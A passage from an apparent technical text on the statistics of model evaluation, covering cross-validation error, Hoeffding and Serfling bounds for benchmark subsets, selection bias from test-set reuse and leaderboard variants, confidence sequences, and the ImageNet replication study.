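Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove this for linear regression by ordinary least squares, with normally distributed noise of constant size. The fitted model's true error depends on its coefficients. The cross-validation score depends only on the residuals, the differences between the data and the model's predictions, which in this setting are independent of the coefficients. Once the input features are known, the score therefore gives no information about whether this data set produced a better or worse model than usual. It estimates the average error of models trained on other data sets of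 the same kind better than it estimates the error of this model.

Bates and colleagues also simulated a classification problem with 90 examples and 1,000 features, only four of which mattered. Ordinary intervals, which treat the test errors as independent, should have missed the true error 10% of the time but missed it 31% of the time. They would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the 10% rate.

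Their remedy, nested cross-validation, sets one fold aside, cross-validates on the rest and compares the resulting score with the score on the fold set aside. Repeating this over many random splits estimates the typical error of the cross-validation score. Intervals built from this estimate had close to the intended coverage in many of their experiments, but they have no finite-sample guarantee.

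### How much do more splits help?

The number of splits is a poor measure of the amount of evidence, but more splits often help more than the usual advice suggests. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) repeatedly split data at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing. They asked how much larger a single test set would have to be to match the precision of the average across splits. They counted only the error from testing on limited data, not real differences in quality between the trained models.

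A simulation used 200 splits, each with 1,000 training and 250 test examples, which produced 50,000 test results. For ridge regression, a form of linear regression, these results were equivalent to a test set of about 1,200 examples, or about five times the original size. For a method that draws new random features each time it trains, they were equivalent to a test set 15 times as large as the original. On real medical images and restaurant and business reviews, 20 splits were equivalent to a test set up to about 11 times as large.

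These gains are approximately K/[1 + (K − 1)ω] for K splits, a formula like the one for the design effect. Here ω is the share of a test set that another split also tests, multiplied by the correlation between two models' errors on the same examples. If all the models make the same errors, ω is 0.2, and the gain is 4.2 for 20 splits and 4.9 for 200. The gain is larger when the models make different errors. Eve and colleagues suggest estimating ω from the first three to five splits and stopping early if it is high.

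Retraining on one fixed split is less useful because the test examples never change. It averages out the randomness of training but leaves the error due to the choice of test examples. The same error remains when a language model attempts the same questions many times.

A single split can also miss a model's occasional failures. Eve and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to predict the star ratings of reviews. XLM-RoBERTa scored higher on roughly 70% to 85% of single splits, but BERT had slightly higher average accuracy because XLM-RoBERTa sometimes failed badly in training. BERT ranked first in 56% of repetitions when scores were averaged over 20 splits, compared with 24% for single splits.

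None of these gains can be counted in Hoeffding's formula. By Jensen's inequality, the average over any number of random splits has at least the guarantee of one split, but the theorem guarantees nothing stronger. The table lists the valid n for each practice with 500 questions or labelled examples.

| Practice | Target | Independent unit | Valid n | Hoeffding half-width, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
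| 10 runs per question | Fixed-question score | Run | 5,000 | 1.9 points |
| 10 runs per question | Population score | Question | 500 | 6.1 points |
| Pass@5 from 10 runs per question | Pass@5 on these questions | Block of 5 runs | 1,000 | 4.3 points |
| Pass@5 from 10 runs per question | Pass@5 in the population | Question | 500 | 6.1 points |
| 10,000 bootstrap resamples | Population score | Question | 500 | 6.1 points |
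| One fold of ten | Accuracy of that fold's model | Test example | 50 | 19.2 points |
| Average of ten folds | Average accuracy of the ten models | Test example within one fold | 50 | 19.2 points |
| Random splits with 100 test examples each | Average accuracy of the trained models | Test example within one split | 100 | 13.6 points |
| Progressive validation on 250 examples | Average accuracy of the 250 models | Test example, new to its model | 250 | 8.6 points |
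| Any cross-validation | Accuracy of a model retrained on all the data | None | None | No guarantee |

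## What do the bounds guarantee when only part of a benchmark is run?

Both inequalities are best suited to estimating the score on a whole benchmark from a random sample of its questions. The grades on all N questions are fixed, so the only randomness is in which questions the evaluator draws.

Correlation between questions therefore doesn't weaken the bounds. Suppose a benchmark has 5,000 questions, but only 500 are distinct, each appearing ten times. The score on a random 500 of the 5,000 is still within 6.1 points of the score on all 5,000 at 95% confidence, because each pick is equally likely to be any of the 5,000 questions.

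### Drawing without replacement

Real evaluators pick each question at most once. This makes the grades dependent, because after an easy question is picked, the remaining ones are slightly harder on average. If evaluators could pick the same question twice, the grades would be independent draws from one list, and Hoeffding's proof would apply directly.

Hoeffding's 1963 paper also covers questions drawn without replacement. In *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement*, Bardenet and Maillard (2013) restate his theorem that, for any continuous convex function f, the expected value of f(sum of the grades) is no larger without replacement than with it. The exponential in Hoeffding's proof is convex, so the half-width of 6.1 points for 500 questions remains valid.

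In fact the dependence helps. The N grades have a fixed total, so the total has zero variance. If one randomly drawn grade has variance σ² and two have covariance c, then Nσ² + N(N − 1)c = 0, which gives c = −σ²/(N − 1). Putting this into the general formula for the variance of an average gives

Var(X̄) = (σ²/n) × (N − n)/(N − 1).

The variance falls to zero when n = N, because an evaluator who has run every question knows the full-benchmark score. Chebyshev's half-width, √(Var(X̄)/δ), also falls to zero, but Hoeffding's half-width would still be 6.1 points after a complete run of a 500-question benchmark.

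Serfling (1974), in *Probability Inequalities for the Sum in Sampling without Replacement*, removed nearly all of this excess. The corrected half-width is

t = (b − a)√(ln(2/δ)/(2n) × [1 − (n − 1)/N]).

The proof uses the average grade of the questions not yet drawn. Drawing one of them at random doesn't change the expected value of that average, so the average is a martingale. The kth draw can move it only within an interval of length (b − a)/(N − k), and Hoeffding's lemma bounds the expected exponential of each move. Because the total grade over all the questions is fixed, a limit on the average of the undrawn questions also limits the average of the drawn ones.

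Serfling's formula still gives a half-width of 0.3 points after a complete run of 500 questions. Serfling remarked that a factor of 1 − n/N would be more natural, since it reaches zero when the run is complete. Bardenet and Maillard came close to that factor by working backwards from the complete benchmark. Their factor, (1 − n/N)(1 + 1/n), is smaller than Serfling's once the subset is more than half the benchmark. Their bound also holds for all larger subsets at once, so an evaluator who runs a larger benchmark in random order can decide after 500 questions to continue, and the half-width calculated for 500 stays valid wherever the evaluation stops.

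The table gives 95% half-widths for a random sample of 500 questions, using the worst-case variance for Chebyshev's inequality and the smaller of the two corrections for Hoeffding's.

| Questions in the benchmark | Chebyshev | Hoeffding, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 600 | 4.1 points | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 7.1 points | 4.3 points |
| 5,000 | 9.5 points | 5.8 points |
| No limit | 10.0 points | 6.1 points |

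The correction matters only when the subset is a sizeable share of the benchmark, but it can then greatly reduce the number of questions needed. The ordinary formula requires 18,445 questions for a half-width of 1 point, while with the correction about 8,000 of MMLU's 14,042 are enough. For right-or-wrong grades, an exact calculation gives an even narrower interval. It replaces the binomial distribution in the Clopper–Pearson method with the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. If a model answers 400 questions correctly out of 500 drawn from a benchmark of 1,000, the exact calculation gives about ±2.5 points, compared with ±4.3 from the corrected formula.

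### Why a hidden factor cancels

Lin and colleagues reach almost the same formula by a different route, which shows what happens to a hidden factor that affects every question. The difference between the subset score and the full score is itself a weighted sum of all N grades. Each question in the subset has weight 1/n − 1/N, and each of the others has weight −1/N. These weights add up to

n(1/n − 1/N) − (N − n)/N = 0.

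Suppose a hidden factor, such as the style of the team that wrote the questions, raises the expected grade on every question by 10 points. The subset score and the full score both rise by 10 points on average, so their expected difference is still zero. Once the hidden factor is fixed, the grades are independent, and the weighted form of Hoeffding's inequality applies. The squared weights add up to 1/n − 1/N, so for grades between 0 and 1 the half-width is

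t = √(ln(2/δ) × (1/n − 1/N)/2).

This is Hoeffding's half-width with the factor that Serfling considered natural. The proof assumes that the grades are exchangeable and come from a sequence that could continue forever. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that no one can establish this from a single benchmark. An evaluator who draws questions at random from a fixed list can avoid the assumption by using Serfling's formula, which gives the same half-widths to two decimal places in the MMLU examples below.

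Other results allow any fixed weights, including the negative ones needed to compare scores on two random halves of a benchmark. *Hoeffding and Bernstein inequalities for weighted sums of exchangeable random variables* (Barber, 2024) proves a bound for lists of length N whose squared half-width exceeds that of Hoeffding's bound for independent draws by a fraction of order (log N)/N. *A Sharper Hoeffding Bound for Weighted Sums of Exchangeable Random Variables* (Lee and Kim, 2026) reduces that fraction to about 3/(2N) and proves that some excess of order 1/N is unavoidable. For a list as long as MMLU, the two fractions are about 0.07% and 0.01%.

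### Six models on MMLU

Lin and colleagues checked this bound against the complete MMLU results of the same six models. Since they had every grade, they could calculate how far scores on random subsets fall from each model's full score. The "typical" column gives the distance that 95% of subsets stay within, averaged over the six models.

| Questions run | Guaranteed half-width | Typical 95% error | Highest rate of misses for any model |
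|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 8.51 points | 5.85 points | 0.65% |
| 500 | 5.96 points | 4.10 points | 0.70% |
| 1,000 | 4.14 points | 2.86 points | 0.63% |
| 5,000 | 1.54 points | 1.06 points | 0.65% |
| 10,000 | 0.73 points | 0.50 points | 0.64% |

The guarantee allows misses in 5% of subsets, but even for the worst model, misses occurred in only about 0.65%. That rate hardly changes with the number of questions, because the half-width and the standard error shrink at the same rate. For a model with accuracy near 50%, the half-width is about 2.7 standard errors, and a normal distribution has 0.66% of its probability beyond that distance from its mean. For the strongest model, with 74% accuracy, the same calculation gives about 0.2%.

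The guaranteed half-width is about 45% larger than the typical error. Running 5,000 questions costs roughly 36% as much as running them all.

### Estimating a score and certifying it

The correction assumes each question has one fixed grade. If a model's answers vary between runs, the subset estimates the score that one particular pass through the benchmark would have given. Hoeffding's ordinary half-width still holds for the fixed-question score, but the corrected half-width may not, because the score would still vary between runs even if every question were included.

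Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, extend the finite list to include repeated runs. They take 880 programming tasks from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and plan five runs of each, with the random seeds fixed in advance. They want to estimate the average score over all 4,400 runs, but their budget allows only 1,100.

If a model gets the same result on all five runs of each task, one run per task gives its exact score, but the evaluator can't tell from those 880 results that the score is exact. Suppose one model has a 40% chance of solving any given task on all five runs and otherwise fails all five, while another solves every task on exactly two of its five runs. For both models, choosing one run per task at random gives 880 independent results, each with a 40% chance of success.

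The target equals the measured score for the consistent model but is exactly 40% for the erratic one, whose measured score typically differs from it by 1.7 points. An interval that is valid for both models must usually contain both the measured score and 40%. Cheng and colleagues prove that, with 880 tasks, any such 95% interval must have an average width of at least about 1 point for some consistent model, even though the estimate for that model has no error.

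Repeated runs help tell the two apart. If a share p of a task's five runs succeed, the variance of one randomly chosen run is p(1 − p), and two different runs disagree with probability 2.5p(1 − p). Dividing the disagreement rate by 2.5 therefore estimates the variance, and an upper limit on the rate also gives an upper limit on the variance. Cheng and colleagues put this limit into Bernstein's inequality. With one run of each task and a second run of 220 randomly chosen tasks, the half-width is 1.0 points if all the pairs agree and 2.1 points if ten disagree. Hoeffding's inequality gives 4.6 points for one run of each task with no repeats.

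For their main experiment, they used a somewhat different interval that bounds the score error and the number of disagreements together. They compared it with a uniform draw of the same number of runs from the 4,400, and calculated an exact interval for that draw. The table gives medians over 16 model configurations, each with 1,000 simulated evaluations.

| Repeats added to the 880 first runs | Interval width, relative to uniform draw | Squared error, relative to uniform draw | Configurations with a narrower interval |
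|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 156% | 11% | 0 of 16 |
| 15 | 97% | 12% | 9 of 16 |
| 88 | 81% | 12% | 14 of 16 |
| 220 | 69% | 13% | 15 of 16 |
| 880 | 68% | 11% | 14 of 16 |

With no repeats, the estimate was much more accurate than the one from a uniform draw, but its guaranteed interval was 56% wider. At the full budget of 1,100 runs, the interval was narrower in 15 of the 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

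The gain depends on having many tasks and models whose results are consistent across runs. In the median configuration, all five runs agreed on 89% of the tasks. For coding agents, whose runs could include up to two complete attempts, the interval was narrower than the one from a uniform draw in only 6 of 144 settings. In calculations that assumed perfectly consistent outcomes and repeated about a tenth of the tasks, the Bernstein interval was 31% wider than the uniform one with 128 tasks and 34% narrower with 512.

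The guarantee also covers only the planned runs. If the runs are independent, an evaluator can extend it to the fixed-question score by adding 2.0 points to each side, which raises the total failure probability from 5% to 10%.

### Choosing the questions some other way

All these guarantees require the evaluator to choose the questions at random, without regard to the model's results. The first 1,000 questions of an MMLU file sorted by subject are not a random sample. They would cover only a few of the 57 subjects, which differ greatly in difficulty.

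The guarantee also doesn't hold when the questions are chosen deliberately, and the resulting estimate is often less accurate than one from a random subset. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared random subsets with several selection methods on 70 benchmarks. On the 44 text benchmarks, the score on a random tenth of the questions differed from the full score by an average of 3.2 points. The error was 6.8 points for Anchor Points, which picks questions to represent groups of similar ones. Using half the questions reduced the random error by about two thirds, to 1.1 points, but reduced the Anchor Points error by only about a third, to 4.7.

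Models tend to find the same questions hard, so an unusually easy random subset raises all their scores together, and testing more models on it does not average the error away. Ling and colleagues propose drawing many random subsets and keeping the one on which a few cheap models score closest to their averages over a larger pool. With a tenth of the questions, this reduced the average error on text benchmarks from 3.2 to 2.7 points. But the chosen subset is no longer a uniform draw, so the ordinary half-width does not apply to it. The union bound still gives a guarantee, since each candidate was a uniform draw before the selection, but the guarantee is weaker. With 100 candidates of 500 questions each, the half-width is 9.1 points instead of 6.1.

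Selecting questions is easier to justify when the aim is to rank models with very few of them. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) estimated the smallest gap between two models that a subset of MMLU-Pro can detect reliably. With 50 questions, the gap was 6.3 points for random subsets and 4.1 for subsets selected with Anchor Points. With 100 questions, it was 4.4 and 3.6, a difference within the margin of error.

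An evaluator may also choose each question based on the answers so far, for example by concentrating on subjects where the model has scored poorly. A plain average of those grades would be too low, but special methods can correct for the choice. Wu and colleagues propose one that uses earlier models' results to decide which questions to ask, and its coverage is guaranteed only as the sample grows. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, construct intervals that remain valid throughout such an evaluation. They found that the intervals shrink more slowly when the choices concentrate on a few questions or are based on poor predictions, and that uniform sampling sometimes beat the adaptive rules.

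These half-widths apply only to the score on the full benchmark, even when the subset is random. If the benchmark's questions are independent draws from a population, so are the questions in a random subset, and Hoeffding's ordinary half-width, without Serfling's correction, applies to the population score. A random 500 questions from a benchmark of 600 then give ±2.5 points for the full-benchmark score and ±6.1 points for the population score.

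## What happens when a test set is reused or the best score is picked?

The guarantee depends on how the evaluator chooses both the model and the questions. Hoeffding's proof assumes the model is fixed before anyone sees its grades. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) that a confidence interval is valid because the model is independent of the test data, and that this independence is easily lost when people reuse the test data. If a developer tries 100 prompts on the same 500 questions and reports the highest score, the ±6.1-point interval is no longer guaranteed.

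### Many models fixed in advance

Suppose the developer fixes k models before running the test. Give each one an interval with failure probability δ/k. By the union bound, the chance that at least one interval misses is at most k × δ/k = δ. Putting δ/k into Hoeffding's formula gives the half-width

t = √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n)).

With 500 questions, the half-width grows from 6.1 points for one model to 9.1 points for 100 models. The models can all answer the same questions, because the union bound holds however their errors are related. With 95% probability, all 100 intervals contain their models' true scores, including the interval for the best-scoring model.

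Adding models widens Hoeffding's interval only slightly because k, the number of models, is inside a logarithm. The half-width is 10.3 points for 1,000 models and 13.2 for a million. With Chebyshev's inequality, dividing δ by k multiplies the half-width by √k, so 100 models would widen the worst-case interval from ±10 points to ±100.

### Why the best score is too high

Suppose 100 models all have a population score of 80%, their errors on the test are independent, and each measured score has a standard error of 1.8 points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score would be about 84.5%, which is 4.5 points above that model's population score. With ten models, the excess would be 2.8 points.

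An ordinary normal interval around the best score would miss the true 80% about 95% of the time. Hoeffding's uncorrected interval of ±6.1 points would miss it only about 2% of the time, because it is much wider than necessary at 80% accuracy. But if the 100 models were guessing on true-or-false questions, the uncorrected Hoeffding interval around the best score would miss the true accuracy more than a quarter of the time.

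The bias is smaller when the models' errors are correlated, because an easy set of questions then raises all the scores together. If every pair of scores has correlation r, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − r). A correlation of 0.75 would halve it, to 2.2 points.

Another option is to pick the best model on 250 of the questions and score only that model on the other 250, which gives a half-width of 8.6 points. This interval is narrower than the one from the union bound whenever the number of models k is more than 2/δ, which is 40 at 95% confidence. The choice of model is less reliable because it uses only half the data, but the interval stays valid even if the developer kept revising the models after seeing their scores on the first half.

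### When each model depends on earlier scores

Developers usually test a prompt, look at the score, change the prompt and test again. The formula for k models does not cover this adaptive process, because the later models depend on the test data.

Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, extend the union bound by counting every model the developer might have tried. A score on n questions can take n + 1 values, from none right to all right. If the developer uses a fixed rule to choose the next model from the scores so far, each model has at most n + 1 possible successors. This gives a tree with about (n + 1)^(k−1) models at the kth step. The tree includes the developer's response to every possible score, so it doesn't depend on the actual test data, and the union bound applies to all the models in it. The logarithm of their number is roughly k ln(n + 1), so the half-width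 grows like √(k ln(n + 1)/n). With 500 questions, the half-width is 24 points for ten adaptively chosen models and 79 points for 100.

Much of that growth is real. Hardt and Recht describe a simple procedure that produces a high score from models that know nothing. We can follow it with 500 true-or-false questions:

1. Take 100 models that toss a coin for every answer. Their scores vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 2.2 points.
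2. Keep the models that scored above 50%. About half of them did, and these have an average score of about 51.8%, purely by luck.
3. Build a new model that answers each question by a majority vote of the ones kept.

On any one test question, about 50 voters are each right with probability 0.518. The expected number of correct votes is 0.9 above half, with a standard deviation of 3.5, so the majority is right about 60% of the time. On new questions, both the majority and each individual voter would be right 50% of the time.

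Each voter's excess over 50% from luck is proportional to 1/√n, and voting multiplies it by a factor proportional to √k. The vote's excess therefore grows like √(k/n), whereas the best single guesser's grows only like √((ln k)/n). The same rate follows from counting the possible votes. The vote depends on whether each of the k guessers beat 50%, so 2ᵏ different votes were possible, and ln(2ᵏ) = k ln 2 takes the place of ln k.

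| Guessers, 500 questions | Excess of best guesser | Excess of majority vote | Half-width for the guessers | Half-width for the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 points | about 3 points | 7.7 points | 10.3 points |
| 100 | 5.6 points | about 10 points | 9.1 points | 27.0 points |
| 500 | 6.8 points | about 21 points | 10.0 points | 59.2 points |

Reusing a test set can inflate a score even when nobody is cheating. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 test examples and 10,000 variables, none of them related to the label. The analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy on the test set was over 63%, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new data.

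### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets a developer check many models against one test set. The developer can study a training set freely but can reach the test set only through the algorithm. For each model, Thresholdout compares its training and test scores, adding random noise to the comparison. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, it returns the training score, and the developer learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the test score with random noise added. It stops answering after it has returned a fixed number of these noisy test scores.

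The noise provides differential privacy, which means that changing any one holdout example barely changes the probability of any sequence of answers. A developer who sees only those answers cannot fit a model closely to the particular examples in the holdout. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer given before the budget runs out is within a chosen distance of the population value. The required number of holdout examples grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, as it does for models fixed in advance. It also grows with the budget, roughly as the square root of the budget when the budget is large.

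The theorem's constants are so large that checking 100 models to within 10 points at 95% confidence, with a budget of one, requires about 1.4 million holdout examples. Testing each model on its own fresh questions would take 41,500 in total, so on these figures Thresholdout saves data only with more than roughly 3,000 models. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use. Their simulation used much less noise, and Thresholdout still kept the reported accuracy within about 4 points of the true accuracy.

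Revealing less about each score also helps, even without noise. Dwork and colleagues' second algorithm, SparseValidate, answers a yes-or-no question about each model, such as whether it beat a given score, and limits how many answers can be yes. If at most three of 100 models get a yes, the tree of possible models shrinks from about 10²⁶⁷ to about 4 million. For 500 questions, the half-width falls from 79 points to 13.8.

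The Ladder algorithm, which Hardt and Recht also describe, applies this idea to leaderboards. It reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. The error in the best score is at most of order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). This bound grows very slowly with the number of submissions, but it shrinks more slowly with n than Hoeffding's half-width does.

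### Why old test sets lasted longer than the theory predicts

Researchers tested models on the same image benchmarks for years. When others collected new test images, the models that had scored higher on the old images generally scored higher on the new ones too. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) offers one explanation. Models tend to get the same images right and wrong, so a test set that makes one model's score too high usually does the same for the others. The union bound adds up the probabilities that each score is far off as if no two scores were ever far off together, so it overstates the chance that at least one is.

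In a comparison of 66 models on the 50,000 test images of ImageNet, a benchmark for recognizing objects in photographs, two models were on average both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%.

Even without allowing for similarity between models, the ordinary union bound guarantees ±1 point for 257,397 models at once on a test set this large, using exact binomial probabilities and an accuracy of 75.6%. Hoeffding's formula would allow only 550. Allowing for similarity raises the limit of 257,397 about fourfold. The limit rises to about 100 million under the stronger assumption that the models all get a set of easy images right and err independently on the rest.

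All these limits apply to models fixed in advance. Mania and colleagues note that a tree of adaptive choices can easily contain 100 million models. With exact scores on 50,000 images, the tree passes that number at the third model. Similarity between models helps with adaptive reuse only to the extent that most branches of the tree lead to nearly the same predictions. This is plausible when someone adjusts an ordinary model, but false when someone takes the majority vote of random guessers.

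Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, give another reason. When each question has m possible answers and the developer starts with no knowledge of them, the worst possible excess falls to about √(k/(mn)), ignoring logarithms, as long as k is small compared with n/m. Reaching the same excess therefore takes about m times as many tests. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, their best deliberate attack raised the score by about 3 points in 5,000 tests. That attack started from a good model's predictions, which narrow the options considerably. By comparison, the vote of guessers would gain about 7 points from 5,000 tests on 50,000 true-or-false questions. A language benchmark with four options per question has much less of this protection than ImageNet.

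### Selection on language-model leaderboards

The image studies concern published models. On a language-model leaderboard, a company may test many versions and publish only one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers, and found that some companies could test models there privately and choose which scores to release. Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4.

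To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with error bars of about ±21 points, and four other models ranked between them. If errors of that size were independent, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. Most of the authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, but the experiment does not depend on anyone's judgment of quality. Arena scores come from a statistical model fitted to all the votes, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to them directly, but picking the highest of several scores still inflates the result.

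Outsiders don't know how many variants a company tried or how similar they were. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) therefore calculates how many hidden variants a published lead could withstand at each assumed level of correlation between them. In the paper's examples, 27 correlated variants require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

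They applied this to 394 pairs of neighboring models from different providers on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average score on six benchmarks. In 391 pairs, the lead was too small to be significant even with no correction for selection. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. On a crowded leaderboard, sampling error alone usually makes the order of neighbors uncertain, and hidden selection matters only for the few larger gaps.

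The top model's lead of 2.61 standard errors was one of these. It exceeds the 1.64 required in a one-sided test of a single model, but not the 2.90 required by the union bound for 27 variants. According to Yang and Chen, the lead would remain significant with 27 hidden variants only if every pair of them had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for quantities they had to estimate.

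That correlation is hard to guess, even for models whose answers are public. Yang and Chen trained five versions of one small model and tested them on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Across all the questions, the typical correlation between two versions' grades was 0.90. But the leaderboard gives each benchmark equal weight, so GSM8K, with 1,319 questions to MMLU's 14,042, contributed 91% of the variance of the average. The correlation between the average scores was only 0.46. Treating MMLU's subjects, rather than its questions, as the random sample raised this correlation to 0.92. By the √(1 − r) rule, 73% of the full selection bias would remain at a correlation of 0.46, and 28% at 0.92.

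Their method assumes that the company fixed its variants before seeing any leaderboard scores. It does not cover the harder case, in which the company builds variants in response to earlier results.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, study a form of adaptive reuse in which software searches for a better prompt using benchmark questions. They argue that an evaluation should estimate how well the whole procedure, searching and then using the result, will perform on new questions. The winning prompt's score on the questions used in the search tends to overstate this. After the search ends, their method takes a fixed shortlist of prompts and a separate pool of questions. It repeatedly splits the pool, using one part to weight the prompts and the other to score them. In tests with 11 open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, using the method could change the conclusion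 about whether tuning had improved on the default prompt. Its intervals are valid only for large samples, and only for the shortlist that the search produced.

### Stopping when the score looks good

An evaluator who tests a single model can make a similar selection by choosing when to stop. Hoeffding's interval has at most a 5% chance of missing the target at any one number of questions, n. If the evaluator recalculates the interval after every question and stops when it looks favorable, each recalculation is another chance to miss. If someone checks an ordinary 95% interval after every 50 questions up to 500, the normal approximation gives about a 19% chance that at least one of the ten intervals misses the target. With no limit on the number of questions, even Hoeffding's interval is certain to miss at some point, because the error eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of the standard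 error.

If the evaluator plans ten checks in advance, the union bound applies to them as it does to ten models, and the half-width at 500 questions is 7.7 points.

A confidence sequence lets an evaluator check the score after every question. It is a series of intervals, one for each n, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the target. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) contrasts this with an ordinary guarantee, which gives a 95% chance for each interval separately, not for all of them together. With a confidence sequence, the evaluator can therefore stop at any time, for any reason, and the guarantee still holds.

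The proof builds on Hoeffding's. For grades between 0 and 1 with expected value μ, define

Mₙ = exp(λΣ(Xᵢ − μ) − nλ²/8).

This is the gambler's money in the betting game that corresponds to Hoeffding's proof. Its expected value is at most 1, so by Markov's inequality, the chance that Mₙ is at least 1/δ at one chosen n is at most δ. Ville's inequality, from 1939, gives the same limit for the chance that M ever reaches 1/δ. If the gambler stops the first time M reaches 1/δ, the expected value of M at stopping is still at most 1, so Markov's inequality applies there too.

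A single λ gives a narrow interval only near one value of n. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, average M over a normal distribution of λ values, both positive and negative. For grades between 0 and 1, the half-width becomes

t = √((n/4 + ρ) × ln((n/4 + ρ)/(ρδ²)))/n.

The evaluator picks ρ before the test to make the interval narrowest near a planned number of questions. For 500 questions and δ = 0.05, the best ρ is about 15.

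| Questions run so far | Hoeffding, n fixed in advance | Confidence sequence tuned for 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 points | 16.7 points |
| 250 | 8.6 points | 9.7 points |
| 500 | 6.1 points | 6.8 points |
| 2,000 | 3.0 points | 3.5 points |
| 5,000 | 1.9 points | 2.3 points |

At 500 questions, allowing a stop at any time adds only 0.7 points to the half-width, less than the union bound adds for ten planned checks. Howard and colleagues also give a simpler formula that doesn't require choosing ρ, but its half-width at 500 questions is 9.1 points.

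Howard and colleagues also construct an empirical Bernstein version, whose width adapts to the observed variance. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) develops a version based on the normal approximation. Its width also adapts to the observed variance, and it works for problems that have no exact method, but its guarantee holds only for large samples.

A confidence sequence for one model does not correct for picking the best of several. An evaluator who monitors 100 models chosen in advance can correct for this by giving each model a sequence with failure probability δ/100. If the sequences are tuned for 500 questions, each has a half-width of 9.8 points at 500 questions, compared with 9.1 points if the number of questions is fixed.

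## Which errors do the bounds leave out?

Chebyshev's and Hoeffding's inequalities limit how far a measured score falls from its own expected value. If that expected value is not the quantity the evaluator wants, the total error has two parts:

X̄ − target = [X̄ − E(X̄)] + [E(X̄) − target].

The Chebyshev and Hoeffding inequalities bound only the sampling error. They don't bound the bias, which stays the same however many questions of the same kind the evaluator adds.

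Suppose the expected score in the running example is 80%, but the model would get only 75% on the questions the evaluator cares about. With 500 questions, Hoeffding's interval of ±6.1 points excludes the 75% score about 27% of the time. With 5,000 questions, the interval narrows to ±1.9 points and excludes it almost every time.

An evaluator who knows that the bias is at most b points can widen the interval by b on each side and keep the guarantee. But the evaluator can't determine b from the grades alone and needs other evidence, such as a check of the answer key, a second judge or a fresh set of questions.

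### Questions that nobody drew at random

Every choice developers make in collecting and filtering questions changes the population those questions represent. The best-documented case is ImageNet. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to repeat the process that produced its 50,000 test images. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period. They hired workers on the same online marketplace, gave them similar instructions, and kept 10,000 images. Every model scored lower on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 points. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

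At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's half-width is 0.6 points for a test set of 50,000 images and 1.4 points for one of 10,000. If both sets were independent draws from one population and the model was fixed in advance, its two scores would differ by at most 1.5 points with at least 95% probability. Under those assumptions, the probability of a gap of 10.7 points or more is below 1 in 10⁸⁰, so at least one of them must be wrong.

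One possible cause of the drop was adaptive reuse of the old images. If so, later models, which had been tuned more on those images, should have lost more accuracy on the new ones. They lost slightly less, because each extra point on the old images went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concede that this does not rule out reuse that inflated every model's score equally.

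They favored another explanation, that the new images were slightly harder. To test how much the filtering mattered, they built three test sets from the same pool of photographs. The sets differed in selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that an image showed the object in its label.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
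| Match the frequencies of the original set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequencies in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Recht and colleagues checked all three sets by hand and removed wrong labels. The choice of filtering rule still changed accuracy by 14 points, more than 20 times the half-width of the Hoeffding interval for the original set.

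This was puzzling because the matched set had about the same average frequency as the original images (0.71) and should have been about as hard. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to noise in the frequencies, which came from only about ten workers per image. They compare the matching to searching a pile of fair coins for matches to rigged coins that always land heads, tossing each fair coin ten times. A few fair coins will land heads all ten times and seem to match, but they will land heads only half the time on later tosses. Similarly, the Flickr pool contained many doubtful images, and some of them got high frequencies by luck.

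When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers, the average frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. They estimate that this mismatch explains 8.1 points of the average 11.7-point drop, leaving 3.6 points (±1.5) unexplained.

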